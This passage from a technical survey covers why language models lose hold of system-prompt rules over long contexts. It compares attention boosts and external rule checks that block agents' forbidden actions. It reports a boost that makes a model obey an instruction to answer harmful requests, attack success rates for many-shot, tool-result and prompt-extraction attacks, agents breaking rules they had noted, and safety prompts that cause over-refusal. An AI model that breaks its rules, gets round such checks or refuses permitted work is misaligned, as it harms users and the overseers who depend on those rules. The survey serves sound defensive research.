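Split-softmax replaces π with π to the power k, where k is a number between 0 and 1, and rescales the remaining weights so that the total is still one:

new weight of a system prompt token = old weight × π^k / π

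new weight of any other token = old weight × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

With π = 0.04 and k = 0.5, the system prompt's share of attention rises to √0.04 = 0.20. Each of its tokens gets five times its old weight, and the weight of every other token is multiplied by 0.80 / 0.96 ≈ 0.83. Li and colleagues apply the rule in every head and layer. Setting k to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 would make the model attend only to the system prompt.

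The rule raises the share by a larger factor when the share is small. Suppose π falls from 0.16 to 0.04 over a conversation. With k = 0.5, the adjusted share falls from 0.40 to 0.20, so it halves instead of dropping to a quarter. Split-softmax with a fixed k therefore slows the decline in attention but does not stop it.

### Against repetition and classifier-free guidance

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other remedies on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One inserted the system prompt again before each user message with a chosen probability. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model twice for every token, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

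adjusted log-probability = log-probability without prompt + a × (log-probability with prompt − log-probability without prompt)

At a = 1 this gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger a strengthens the prompt's effect.

The researchers chose one system prompt from each of five categories, which gave 20 ordered pairs, and ran conversations of 16 turns. Any of the three remedies can raise adherence if applied strongly enough, but may also damage the model's other abilities. The researchers therefore asked questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, partway through the conversations, and compared the remedies at settings that lowered accuracy on it by the same amount.

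Averaged over all turns, split-softmax matched or beat the other two methods at any given drop in MMLU score. It did as well as repetition without taking up room in the context, and it reached higher adherence at larger drops.

At an MMLU loss of about 0.5, the methods rank differently when adherence is measured by turn instead of averaged. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly in extended conversations. Split-softmax did better than repetition in the earlier turns but worse in the later ones, probably because each repetition places a fresh copy of the prompt close to the next answer, while split-softmax relies on the original prompt's share of attention, which keeps falling. Later turns matter most for length-dependent decay, so the average overstates how well split-softmax counters it.

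Split-softmax did less well in a later test by Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), reported in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. On benchmarks that included realistic system prompts from public chatbot collections, they saw little improvement at any setting, even when they applied the rule only to some of the middle layers.

Classifier-free guidance did better in tests by Mu and colleagues. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it raised the pass rate from 62% to 79% on cases where up to 20 examples of unrelated tasks distracted the model from its instructions. With a version they had already trained to follow system prompts, the rate rose only from 81% to 84%. They chose the strongest configuration for each benchmark, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated. Most of the tests were also short, and they do not show whether either method slows a decline over a long run.

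### Why a fixed prompt's share falls as 1/t

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly. If the prompt has P tokens and t tokens follow it, the prompt's share is

π = P / (P + t)

A 100-token prompt gets 10% of the attention after another 900 tokens and 1% after another 9,900. When t is much larger than P, the prompt's share is close to P / t, so doubling t roughly halves the share.

Trained heads do not spread attention evenly, but there is a limit to how uneven the weights can be. A token's weight is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. If Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, no token can receive more than e^Δ times the average weight. It follows that

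π ≤ e^Δ × P / (P + t)

If Δ does not grow with the context, this upper limit also shrinks as 1/t. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues had already proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that the weight on each token must shrink this way when the scores are bounded.

The limit is loose for trained models. When Veličković and colleagues fed a file of about 4,000 tokens to Google's Gemma models, the gap averaged 5.7 across the heads of the 2B model. Since e^5.7 is about 300, a head with that gap could, under the formula, give a 100-token prompt all of its attention until the context reached 30,000 tokens.

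This is compatible with the plateaus that Li and colleagues saw, because a trained head's attention to the prompt can stay steady for a while. Xiang argues that drift follows from a growing context, whatever the pattern of dialogue. But the sharp drops between replies suggest that the dialogue does matter, at least in the one head that Li and colleagues plotted.

### What the theorem proves, and what Xiang measured

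The theorem's name comes from physics, where a black hole is said to have "no hair" because it retains almost nothing about the matter it formed from. Xiang asked how much a model's internal state retains of its prompt. To measure this, Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the internal states at the same point in that text. Because the text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts. For a model with L layers, Xiang proved that

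difference after t tokens ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L − 1) / t

The constant C depends on the model but not on the length of the text. The logarithm accounts for an indirect route from the prompt to the output, which Xiang calls relay, where later tokens absorb some information about the prompt and the model can pick it up from them. Division by t eventually outweighs the logarithm, so the difference goes to zero. The proof assumes that scores are bounded and that the internal states never come too close to zero before the model rescales them, which Xiang checked on sample texts.

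The result is conditional on the text that follows the prompt. In ordinary use, the prompt shapes that text, so its influence can persist there. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from a short stretch of output after 512 tokens, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing. It could not detect changes in the prompt's detail, wording or genre.

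A model that starts in French has French text to continue, even if the instruction has lost its influence. This resembles Gamage's explanation of why some prohibitions fade faster than requirements, since obeying a prohibition may leave nothing in the text to copy. The evidence comes from only three scenes, and Qwen switched language partway through some runs.

For trained models, the bound is far too loose to be useful at realistic lengths. C contains the factor e^Δ, and the gap Δ was typically 17 to 18 in the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m and larger in deeper layers. Since e^17 is about 24 million, a 30-token prompt would need to be followed by more than 700 million tokens before the bound began to restrict anything, while Pythia's context window is 2,048 tokens.

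The effect at practical lengths therefore has to be measured. Xiang found that the difference between the two internal states shrank roughly as t^−α. Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. With α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when the text becomes ten times as long. The difference shrank faster in trained models because training weakened relay.

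In a late layer of Pythia-160m, the effect of changing one word in the prompt decayed about as fast as the effect of replacing the whole prompt with an unrelated sentence, with exponents of 0.69 and 0.70. The bigger change had a bigger effect at the start, but the effect did not last proportionally longer.

These exponents come from five models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the texts were at most 2,048 tokens long. In most layers of the Qwen models, the decline also slowed towards the end of that range. Extending the curve to an agent session of 100,000 tokens would be guesswork.

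### Why attention weights can mislead

Both remedies assume that the system prompt's content has more influence when the model attends to it more, and there is some support for this. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the version of LLaMA2-7B trained with human feedback attended more to the system prompt than the version trained without it. *HIPO* (2026) found a similar shift after training a model to comply with its system prompt, although the training did not target attention directly.

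But a head can give a token a large weight and get little information from it. Many heads put much of their attention on tokens with almost no content, known as attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token in the context often receives the highest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models.

The attention sink weakens split-softmax because the system prompt comes first, so π includes the sink. Suppose the sink takes 60% of a head's attention and the words of the rule take 4%. With k = 0.5, π rises from 0.64 to 0.80, and the weight on each word of the rule increases by only 25%. If π excluded the sink, that weight would increase fivefold. Xiang's boost excludes the sink by skipping the first token of the prompt.

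Relay causes the opposite error, because a head may put little attention on the prompt while drawing on later tokens that carry information about it. In the trained Pythia-160m, from the third layer on, relay accounted for about half of the prompt's remaining trace near the end of the text. Attention weights predicted the measured rate of forgetting only during a brief period early in training. Before that, they did not reflect the effect of relay, and afterwards sinks dominated them.

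Xiang adjusted each head separately so that its attention to the prompt would stop declining. In the fully trained model, the prompt's measured influence then grew with length instead of staying level. Here too, an operator who sees π recover still has to test whether the agent obeys the rule.

### A boost that grows with the context

Xiang's practical remedy adds the following amount to the scores of the prompt's tokens:

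boost = s × ln((P + t) / P)

Adding to a token's score multiplies its weight before the weights are scaled to sum to one. With s = 1, each prompt token's weight is multiplied by (P + t) / P, which cancels the 1/t decline under even attention. With s = 0.5, the prompt's share still declines, but roughly as one over the square root of the length. Split-softmax with k = 0.5 has almost the same effect under even attention. When π would be 4%, split-softmax raises the share to 20% and Xiang's boost raises it to 17%. The results can differ more in a trained model, because split-softmax depends on each head's actual share while Xiang's boost depends only on length.

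Xiang measured the boost's harm to performance as a rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long passage just after the prompt. The table shows results for the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160m. A lower α means slower forgetting.

| Strength s | α, prompt boosted | Perplexity | α, placebo | Perplexity |
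|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | unchanged | 0.65 | unchanged |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The placebo slowed forgetting much less, so the effect comes mainly from attention to the prompt, not from disturbing the model. Up to half strength, perplexity rises only slightly. This measurement probably overstates the increase because the texts were unrelated to the prompts, and attending to an irrelevant prompt makes prediction harder. In a preliminary run on text that the model had generated from its prompt, half strength raised perplexity by only 1.3%. Adjusting each head separately raised perplexity by at least 140%, which makes that version impractical.

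To test adherence, Xiang told two small chat models to answer only in French and had them write 2,048 tokens. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% at s = 0.5. For the 1.5B version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

Another experiment with the 1.5B model comes closer to testing decay. Over eight turns, a user writing in English kept asking for the next chapter of a story. Without a boost, the French share was 90% in the first reply and between 81% and 87% in later replies. Xiang compared two strengths of the growing boost with constant boosts of the same average size.

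| Boost | French share, last three turns | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81–87% (all turns after the first) | 78% |
| Growing, s = 0.1 | 90% | 84% |
| Constant, same average | 94% | 84% |
| Growing, s = 0.25 | 96% | 91% |
| Constant, same average | 94% | 88% |

Every boost brought measured adherence back to its first-turn level or higher, but Xiang calls the differences trends, not significant effects. The untreated model had lost less than ten points. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so the best result, 91% against 78%, is a difference of four conversations.

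French is also a favorable case, because each French reply makes another more likely. Xiang's behavioral tests used small chat models, and Li and colleagues used a larger but much older one. No agent in either study called a tool, deleted a file or had to wait for approval, so the results do not measure how a boost affects safety-critical actions. The studies also did not test whether a boosted model refuses more requests that its rules allow.

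The clearest new failure is that the model starts to write about its instruction. When the 1.5B model wrote a single long output, the share of texts whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, because Xiang forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In the eight-turn conversations, where replies could end naturally, the increase appeared mainly in the first reply, and later replies stayed at the normal level. If an agent's system prompt contains confidential rules, even one reply that discusses them could leak them. Replies in these conversations were also about 10% shorter.

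The constant boosts did about as well as the growing ones, although the theory of dilution implies that growing boosts should work better. Xiang concludes that the benefit comes from the extra attention to the instruction, not from how the boost changes.

That conclusion may not hold for much longer contexts. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the score advantage needed to keep a fixed share of attention on a few tokens grows with the logarithm of the context's length. If all other scores are equal, keeping 20% of attention on a 100-token prompt requires an advantage of 3.2 in a 10,000-token context and 5.5 in a 100,000-token context. A constant boost of 3.2 would leave the prompt with 2.4% of attention in the longer context. Eight chat turns are probably too few for that difference to appear.

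## Fixed, adaptive and trained attention boosts and their side effects

Split-softmax and Xiang's boost both get stronger as the system prompt gets further back in the conversation. InstABoost, a simpler method, applies the same boost at every length. SpotLight adjusts its boost so that the instructions keep a minimum share of attention. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) introduced InstABoost in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* and compared it with SpotLight and an older method, PASTA, on 15 tasks. They found that a model can attend to an instruction so strongly that it neglects the user's question.

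### Three rules and what they do as the context grows

Like Xiang's boost, all three methods multiply the attention weights of chosen tokens and then rescale all the weights.

PASTA works only in selected attention heads, where it multiplies the attention weight of every token outside the instruction by a small number, usually 0.01. The operator finds these heads by steering one at a time on sample tasks, which can take thousands of runs for each model and task. InstABoost needs no such search, because it multiplies the weight of every instruction token by the same factor M in all heads and layers.

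Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, designed SpotLight to intervene only where attention is too low. In each head, it measures the instruction's current share of attention, π. If π is below a target, SpotLight multiplies the weight of each instruction token by target / π. After rescaling, the three rules give these new shares:

InstABoost: M × π / (1 + (M − 1) × π)

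PASTA, in a selected head: π / (π + 0.01 × (1 − π))

SpotLight, when π is below the target: target / (1 + target − π)

With M = 5, InstABoost raises an attention share of 0.04 to 0.20 / 1.16 = 0.17. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token instruction would have a share of 0.04 in a context of 2,500 tokens, 0.01 in 10,000 and 0.001 in 100,000. The table shows the instruction's share at all three lengths.

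| Context | Share without a boost | InstABoost, M = 5 | PASTA, selected head | SpotLight, target 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 tokens | 4% | 17% | 81% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 tokens | 1% | 5% | 50% | 9.2% |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% | 9.1% |

A constant boost raises the attention share at every length but doesn't stop it from shrinking as the context grows. To keep the share at 17% in the longest context, an operator would have to raise M from 5 to about 208, but Guardieiro and colleagues tried values only up to 20. PASTA also applies a constant boost, by a factor of 100 in fewer heads, so the share shrinks there too. With SpotLight, the share hardly changes. Rescaling always leaves it slightly below the target, but with a target of 10% it cannot fall below 9.1%.

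The theory in the InstABoost paper leads to the same conclusion. It treats a model's next step as a contest between m applicable rules from the instruction and k competing rules from the rest of the context. A boost makes the instruction harder to override by this factor:

(m × M + k) / (m + k)

With M = 5 and five rules on each side, the factor is 3, but with 95 competing rules it falls to 1.2, so the boost has almost no effect. The model's own intermediate conclusions count as competitors, so k grows with every step even if the user adds nothing.

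SpotLight's guarantee depends on which tokens the operator marks. If the marked text includes the attention sink at the start of the context, its measured share of attention may already exceed the target, and SpotLight will then do nothing even if the words of the rule get almost no attention. Venkateswaran and Contractor marked only the list of instructions, which avoids the problem.

### Fifteen tasks with one question each

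Guardieiro and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each task paired a short instruction with a set of questions. Six instructions were to answer as if feeling an emotion, such as sadness, and four were to answer as if seeking power or wealth. Two were to comply with harmful requests, two were to answer correctly, and one was to write text that was not toxic. They used a classifier, a second language model or an answer key to check whether each response followed the instruction. The table gives average success rates.

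| Instruction | No boost | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express an emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Seek power or wealth | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Comply with harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |
| Answer correctly | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoid toxic text | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

InstABoost did best overall, but no boost improved on the plain instruction at avoiding toxic text, the task closest to an ordinary safety rule. The differences on that task are within the margin of error.

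The result for harmful requests shows that InstABoost works, but also that using it for safety could be risky. The model was instructed to begin with "Sure," and to answer even if the response might be harmful. Without a boost, its safety training kept it from following this instruction in every case. With InstABoost, it followed the instruction in more than half of the cases. A boost could also make a model follow a false rule that an attacker has slipped into the marked text.

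The comparison also favors InstABoost somewhat. The researchers chose its strength separately for each task from a wide range, but tried only five targets for SpotLight and a single setting for PASTA. They picked the strength with the highest success rate among those that kept the text reasonably fluent, without considering whether the text was relevant to the question.

### Obeying the instruction and ignoring the question

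A language model rated the fluency and relevance of the answers from 0 to 2. A relevant answer had to engage with the question but didn't have to be correct. On the six emotion tasks, SpotLight had the highest success rate but the lowest average fluency, at 1.42, compared with 1.74 for InstABoost, 1.76 for the instruction alone and 1.81 for PASTA.

The relevance of SpotLight's answers fell steeply as the researchers raised the target on two tasks examined in detail. In one example, the instruction called for sadness and the user asked how the model defined art. With a target of 0.2, the model gave a gloomy answer about art. With a target of 0.4, it wrote that it felt a deep sense of sadness as it answered, and never mentioned art. That answer scored 0 for relevance but would still count as obeying the instruction. In another task, a user asked whether the model would fabricate evidence against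 a corrupt politician. The model under SpotLight replied, "I seek to stop the politician as if you were seeking power," copying the second half of the sentence from the instruction.

InstABoost's answers lost little relevance on the same two tasks, even at M = 19. However, one published answer from the anger task, to a user who asked which country is called the Land of the Rising Sun, is an angry rant at the user that names no country before the excerpt ends.

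Guardieiro and colleagues blame SpotLight's adjustable boost, which can leave too little attention for the user's text. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is that SpotLight strongly boosts the instruction even in heads that barely attend to it. In a head that gives the instruction 4% of its attention, InstABoost with M = 19 raises the share to 44%, and SpotLight with a target of 0.4 raises it to 29%. In a head that gives the instruction 0.1%, InstABoost raises the share to only about 2%, but SpotLight still raises it to 29%. Such a head may have been attending to something else, such as the user's question, and SpotLight diverts much of that attention.

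If that explanation is right, the side effect comes from the same property that keeps SpotLight effective as the context grows. The method cannot distinguish a head whose attention to the instruction has been diluted by thousands of new tokens from one that never attended to it, so it raises both to the same level. An agent might then keep restating its rules and stop working on the task.

### SpotLight's own results

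Venkateswaran and Contractor report much better results for SpotLight. They tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all with a target of 0.1. On IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions that a program can check, the models followed every instruction in an average of 43% of prompts with neither method, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight. With ten instructions per prompt, SpotLight raised the average from 17% to 23%.

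The researchers also checked, less directly, whether answers lost relevance. SpotLight improved scores on most types of constraint in ComplexBench, a benchmark that gives no credit for a correctly formatted text on the wrong topic. In most comparisons, a reward model, which rates responses by how much people would probably like them, scored SpotLight's answers above the untreated model's 49% to 58% of the time. SpotLight also improved answers to questions about a set of ten paragraphs, but the researchers had boosted the two paragraphs that contained the answer. This helps users who know where the relevant facts are, but it is weak evidence about whether boosting a rule harms the task.

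The two papers probably disagree mainly because they used different boost strengths. The worst example in the InstABoost paper comes from a target four times as high as the one used by Venkateswaran and Contractor, who also show an extreme target producing incoherent text. The tasks differ too, since a model can express sadness without answering anything, but most formatting rules require some content to format.

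One SpotLight experiment comes close to measuring decay. Models received five formatting rules at the start of a conversation and then five unrelated requests, with all earlier answers kept in the context. Accuracy fell by 18.2% over the conversation without a boost and by 9.3%, about half as much, with SpotLight. For IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, the drop shrank from 22.1% to 6.3%. SpotLight also improved accuracy in every turn.

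In a side comparison, repeating the rules at every turn reduced the drop for an untreated model from about 20% to about 5%. SpotLight without repetition reached higher accuracy, and combining the two helped further. Operators who cannot change a model's attention can therefore get much of the protection against decline by repeating the rules, at least over five turns.

### False refusals of harmless requests

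Venkateswaran and Contractor also tested a rule that resembles a real safety policy. The system prompt listed forbidden topics and told the model to respond to them with "I cannot answer" and to answer everything else normally. On 2,000 harmful requests, SpotLight raised the refusal rate by 6.2% on average, and the rate of refusals using that exact phrase by 9.7%. On 210 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, the models answered about 2% more often with SpotLight than without it, although Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B answered slightly less often.

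PASTA did much worse on the harmless requests. Two of the seven models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, refused all of them. As the earlier calculation shows, PASTA can direct most of a selected head's attention to the instruction, so the models may have attended mainly to a list of forbidden topics and little to the actual question. SpotLight has the same weakness at higher targets, where refusals of harmful requests increased but answers to harmless ones fell notably.

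Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, object that such methods can only strengthen an instruction, not reduce its influence below the normal level when a request is harmless and the instruction gets in the way. The formulas confirm this, since no setting of the three rules lowers the instruction's share of attention.

Their evidence shows that even an unboosted safety instruction causes false refusals. They gave Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, one sentence telling it to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. This reduced the share of harmful requests it complied with from 26.5% to 13.8%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 11.6% to 19.6%.

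Dherin and colleagues then rewrote the instruction so that it would affect the two kinds of request differently. They compared the model's internal activations at the end of a request with and without the instruction, and summarized the difference in one number:

λ = (activation with instruction · activation without) / |activation without|²

The dot stands for the inner product of the two vectors. When the instruction has no effect, λ is 1. The researchers searched for a version of the instruction that made λ large for harmful requests and kept it near 1 for harmless ones, by minimizing

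− average of λ² over harmful requests + ρ × average of (1 − λ²)² over harmless requests

The weight ρ sets how heavily the search penalizes an effect on harmless requests. At low values, the model complied with fewer than 2% of harmful requests but refused more than half of the harmless ones. At intermediate values, the best version of the sentence reduced harmful compliance by 3.9 percentage points and false refusals by 4.0, compared with the original. Both improvements were statistically significant, though small.

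This experiment supports the idea that strengthening a safety instruction indiscriminately leads to over-refusal, but it doesn't establish how much over-refusal an attention boost causes, because Dherin and colleagues did not test one. SpotLight's results at a target of 0.1 suggest that a mild boost need not cause any. This may be because the boosted text also told the model to answer everything else, so the boost strengthened that instruction along with the prohibition. Operators who use a boost could therefore write their permissions into the marked text too.

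The objection matters more for agents than for chatbots. A rule against deleting emails without approval is irrelevant to most of an agent's steps, such as reading a message or drafting a reply, but an always-on boost strengthens the rule during those steps too.

### The speed problem and spectral steering

Attention boosts can also slow a model down, especially in the long contexts where they are most needed. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the full table of weights has about 19 million entries per head for 4,400 tokens and 10 billion for 100,000. Most current systems use a program such as FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks and never stores the whole table. PASTA edits the table after the model has computed it, so it cannot use such a program.

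SpotLight has a similar difficulty because it must add up the weights on the instruction before choosing a boost. On short prompts, it increased Llama 3.1 8B's average response time from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds on IFEval and from 3.7 to 4.2 seconds on the refusal test. Venkateswaran and Contractor also report that SpotLight rules out certain caching methods and uses more memory.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid the table altogether. A model computes each attention score by multiplying two vectors, a query from the token that is looking and a key from the token it looks at. Their method, SEKA, changes the keys of the marked tokens beforehand:

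new key = key + g × P × key

Here g sets the strength, and the matrix P picks out the directions in which keys shift when a passage becomes relevant to the question. To find these directions, the researchers recorded the keys of the same passages once with a relevant question and once with an irrelevant one. SEKA edits only the heads whose keys differed clearly between the two cases. The rest of the computation, including FlashAttention, is unchanged.

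The table shows the overhead for Qwen3-8B with prompts of about 4,400 tokens. The AdaSEKA variant selects among four sets of directions based on the prompt.

| Method | Time per prompt | Peak memory, ten prompts at once |
|---|---|---|
| No boost | 0.55 seconds | 27.6 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 seconds | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 seconds | 43.2 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 seconds | 50.8 GB |

SEKA also worked at least as well as PASTA on most tests. In one, the prompt stated an old fact and a new one, and the model had to use the new one. Qwen3-4B did so in 45% of cases without help, 97% with PASTA and 99% with SEKA. Qwen3-4B gained less on a test of following an instruction, which was to replace "he" and "she" with "they". On the stricter of two scores, it reached 90.5 without help, 93.3 with SEKA and 93.9 when the researchers just put asterisks around the instruction. The asterisks did not help Gemma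 3 4B, but SEKA raised its score from 35 to 81.

The choice of directions and heads matters a great deal. Steering with random directions in all heads lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the pronoun task to 37, far below its score without steering.

Another SEKA test used 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually overlook answers in the middle passages. Boosting those passages with SEKA corrected this, but boosting all 30 made it slightly worse in some cases. PASTA lowered accuracy both when it boosted the middle passages and when it boosted all 30. Operators may therefore benefit more from boosting a few critical rules than from boosting a system prompt of thousands of tokens.

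SEKA solves the speed problem but probably not the length problem. Its edit to a key doesn't depend on how much text follows, so the marked tokens should lose attention as the context grows, much as they do with InstABoost.

### A separate route to the system prompt

*CALYREX* (Li, 2026) adds new attention layers in which every token can attend only to the system prompt, so the system prompt does not have to compete for attention there. The attention weights in these layers add up to one over the system prompt, however long the conversation gets. The model adds the result to the output of its ordinary layers, where dilution can still occur.

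The new layers have to learn what to pass on. Their output starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training on 50,000 general examples then adjusts only these layers. Li tried different positions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, settled on placing five new layers in the last eighth of the network, and then used the same arrangement in Llama 3.1 8B.

To separate the effect of the design from that of the training data, Li trained a control model on the same examples. The control had equally large additions in the same places, but no special access to the system prompt. In the first four rows of the table, higher is better. The last three rows give attack success rates.

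| Test | Original model | Control | CALYREX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting instructions (IFEval) | 71.2% | 61.7% | 69.1% |
| The same with long essays inserted | 41.4% | 31.8% | 33.9% |
| System prompt adherence over several turns | 60.8% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
| Following privileged rules against hostile input | 11.1% | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| Attacks hidden in tool results | 82.0% | 71.6% | 81.9% |
| Attacks with many examples of compliance | 10.0% | 38.1% | 25.0% |
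| Attempts to extract the system prompt | 7.8% | 7.2% | 6.8% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 7.4 points on formatting instructions and 16.3 points over several turns, and a 13-point reduction in attacks with many examples. These figures compare CALYREX with the control, but CALYREX did worse than the original model on all three tests. Li attributes the damage to the training data and argues that the new layers limited it. The control supports this, but an operator who added CALYREX to Llama today would get a model that follows its system prompt less well.

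The many-shot attack fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which resemble an agent's history of its own violations. This attack succeeded against CALYREX two and a half times as often as against the original model. The new layers also did not help against instructions hidden in tool results, the most common route for attacks on agents, and the control did better there.

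The test with inserted essays measures the effect of length most directly. Li moved the task into the system prompt and put up to about 32,000 tokens of essays between it and the final request. Compared with the ordinary test, the original model's score fell by 30 points and CALYREX's by 35. A route immune to dilution should have made the drop smaller. The training examples had at most 2,048 tokens, so the new layers were not trained on long contexts. In the smaller model, their output was also only 2% to 4% as large as that of the neighboring attention layers, which may be too small to offset dilution elsewhere.

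The layers also add a fixed overhead. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they increased the number of parameters by 12%, the time to read a prompt by 18% to 20%, and the time to write each token by 12% to 13%.

None of these five papers tests its method on a long agent run with safety rules. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave tool use and very long contexts to future work, and Dherin and colleagues do the same for multi-turn conversations. Like split-softmax, the methods require access to a model's internals, and CALYREX also requires training.

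## Rule checks that run outside the conversation in a robot-control system

Repetition, pinning, reminders and attention boosts are meant to make the model follow a rule, but the model can still break it. An external monitor checks the agent's actions without working from the agent's full context, so it can stop a forbidden action even if the model has lost track of the rule. Some monitors are language models, but the simplest are fixed programs. SafeHarness, the robot-control system that Xu and colleagues built, uses a fixed program to keep a robot arm away from an obstacle.

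### Checking a route before the arm moves

The agent is a language model that writes short programs to control the arm. In one task, it must put a carton of orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. A successful run averages about 400 steps, and the ban on touching the bottle stays near the start of the context. In a failed run without the harness, the agent mentioned the bottle in its reasoning and then moved the arm through it.

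SafeHarness divides each task into phases that end when the gripper picks up or releases something. Each phase has four steps:

1. A segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, draws a box around the target and another around the obstacle. The harness stores the obstacle's box outside the context.
2. The language model proposes a route as a series of waypoints.
3. A program compares the route with the stored box. It rejects the route if the gripper, or an object in the gripper, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The model then has to propose another route.
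4. The arm follows the accepted route, and the program repeats the test before each segment. If the gripper stalls more than 3 cm short of a waypoint, the agent plans a new route from there.

A separate check covers the grasp. If the gripper would come within 2 cm of the obstacle at the target, the harness makes it approach from the side farthest from the obstacle. If no side is clear, the harness turns the gripper and lowers it vertically.

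The program's verdict depends on the route, the box and what the gripper is holding, but not on the conversation. The same route therefore gets the same verdict early and late in a run, even if compaction has deleted the rule. The model may still propose more bad routes as the context grows. The harness would then reject more of them, and the decay would cause delays or unfinished tasks instead of collisions.

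### Collisions with and without the harness

Xu and colleagues used SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It adds an obstacle, such as a mug or a book, to each of 16 household tasks. The obstacle is in one of two places, next to the target or on the way to the destination, which gives 32 scenes. They ran each scene ten times and counted a collision if the obstacle moved by more than 1 mm.

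The experiment compared three setups. In the first, the language model controlled the arm directly. The second added stored skills from earlier tasks and a trained robot-control model for grasping. Both relied on the prompt to prevent collisions. The third added the harness to the second setup.

| Model | Setup | Task completed | Collision | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | model alone | 31.3% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
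| GPT-5.5 | with skills | 56.2% | 56.2% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | with skills and harness | 78.8% | 13.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | model alone | 34.4% | 37.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | with skills | 50.0% | 65.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | with skills and harness | 81.2% | 8.1% | 78.1% |

In tests on a real robot arm, with 40 trials per setup, the harness cut GPT-5.5's collision rate from 55% to 17.5% and raised its task success rate from 27.5% to 65%.

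These gains do not show how much decay the harness reversed, because there was no comparison of short and long runs. The results also suggest a cause other than length. When the obstacle was next to the target, giving GPT-5.5 stored skills raised its collision rate from 57% to 82%. The agent had learned those skills in scenes without obstacles and replayed them unchanged.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the check either, because the harness also gave the agent object boxes and a planning procedure. The route part alone lowered collisions to 23% for GPT-5.5 and 20% for Astra, while the grasping part alone lowered them only to 46% and 51%.

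With skills but no harness, the newer and stronger GPT-6 Astra collided more often than GPT-5.5. The whole difference came from scenes with the obstacle on the path, where Astra collided in 51% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 31%. Without skills, Astra collided less often. Using a stronger model did not remove the problem, but these results are not evidence that stronger models are generally less safe.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found something similar in software. They wrote four small programs that checked changes to airline bookings in τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark. The checks raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o mini and from 61.2% to 71.6% with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. With GPT-5.2, the checks blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs.

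### Checking company policies at every tool call

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates the writing of rule checks. A language model reads a company's written policy five times and proposes rules, each linking a tool to a condition from a fixed list that people prepared. A program discards or repairs rules that cannot work and keeps those that a majority of the five readings produced. For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool for basic economy bookings.

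During a run, a second program, the gate, checks every tool call against these rules. It keeps its own record of facts from tool results and the user's messages, and ignores the agent's claims. If the agent says that the user has agreed to a cancellation, the gate still looks for the user's own "yes". Each "yes" covers one change, so the agent has to ask again before the next. When the gate blocks a call, it sends the agent the rule that applied.

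Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks with gemma-4-26B, an open model with 26 billion parameters. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because using the gate's own rules would have been circular.

| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to records that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
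| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
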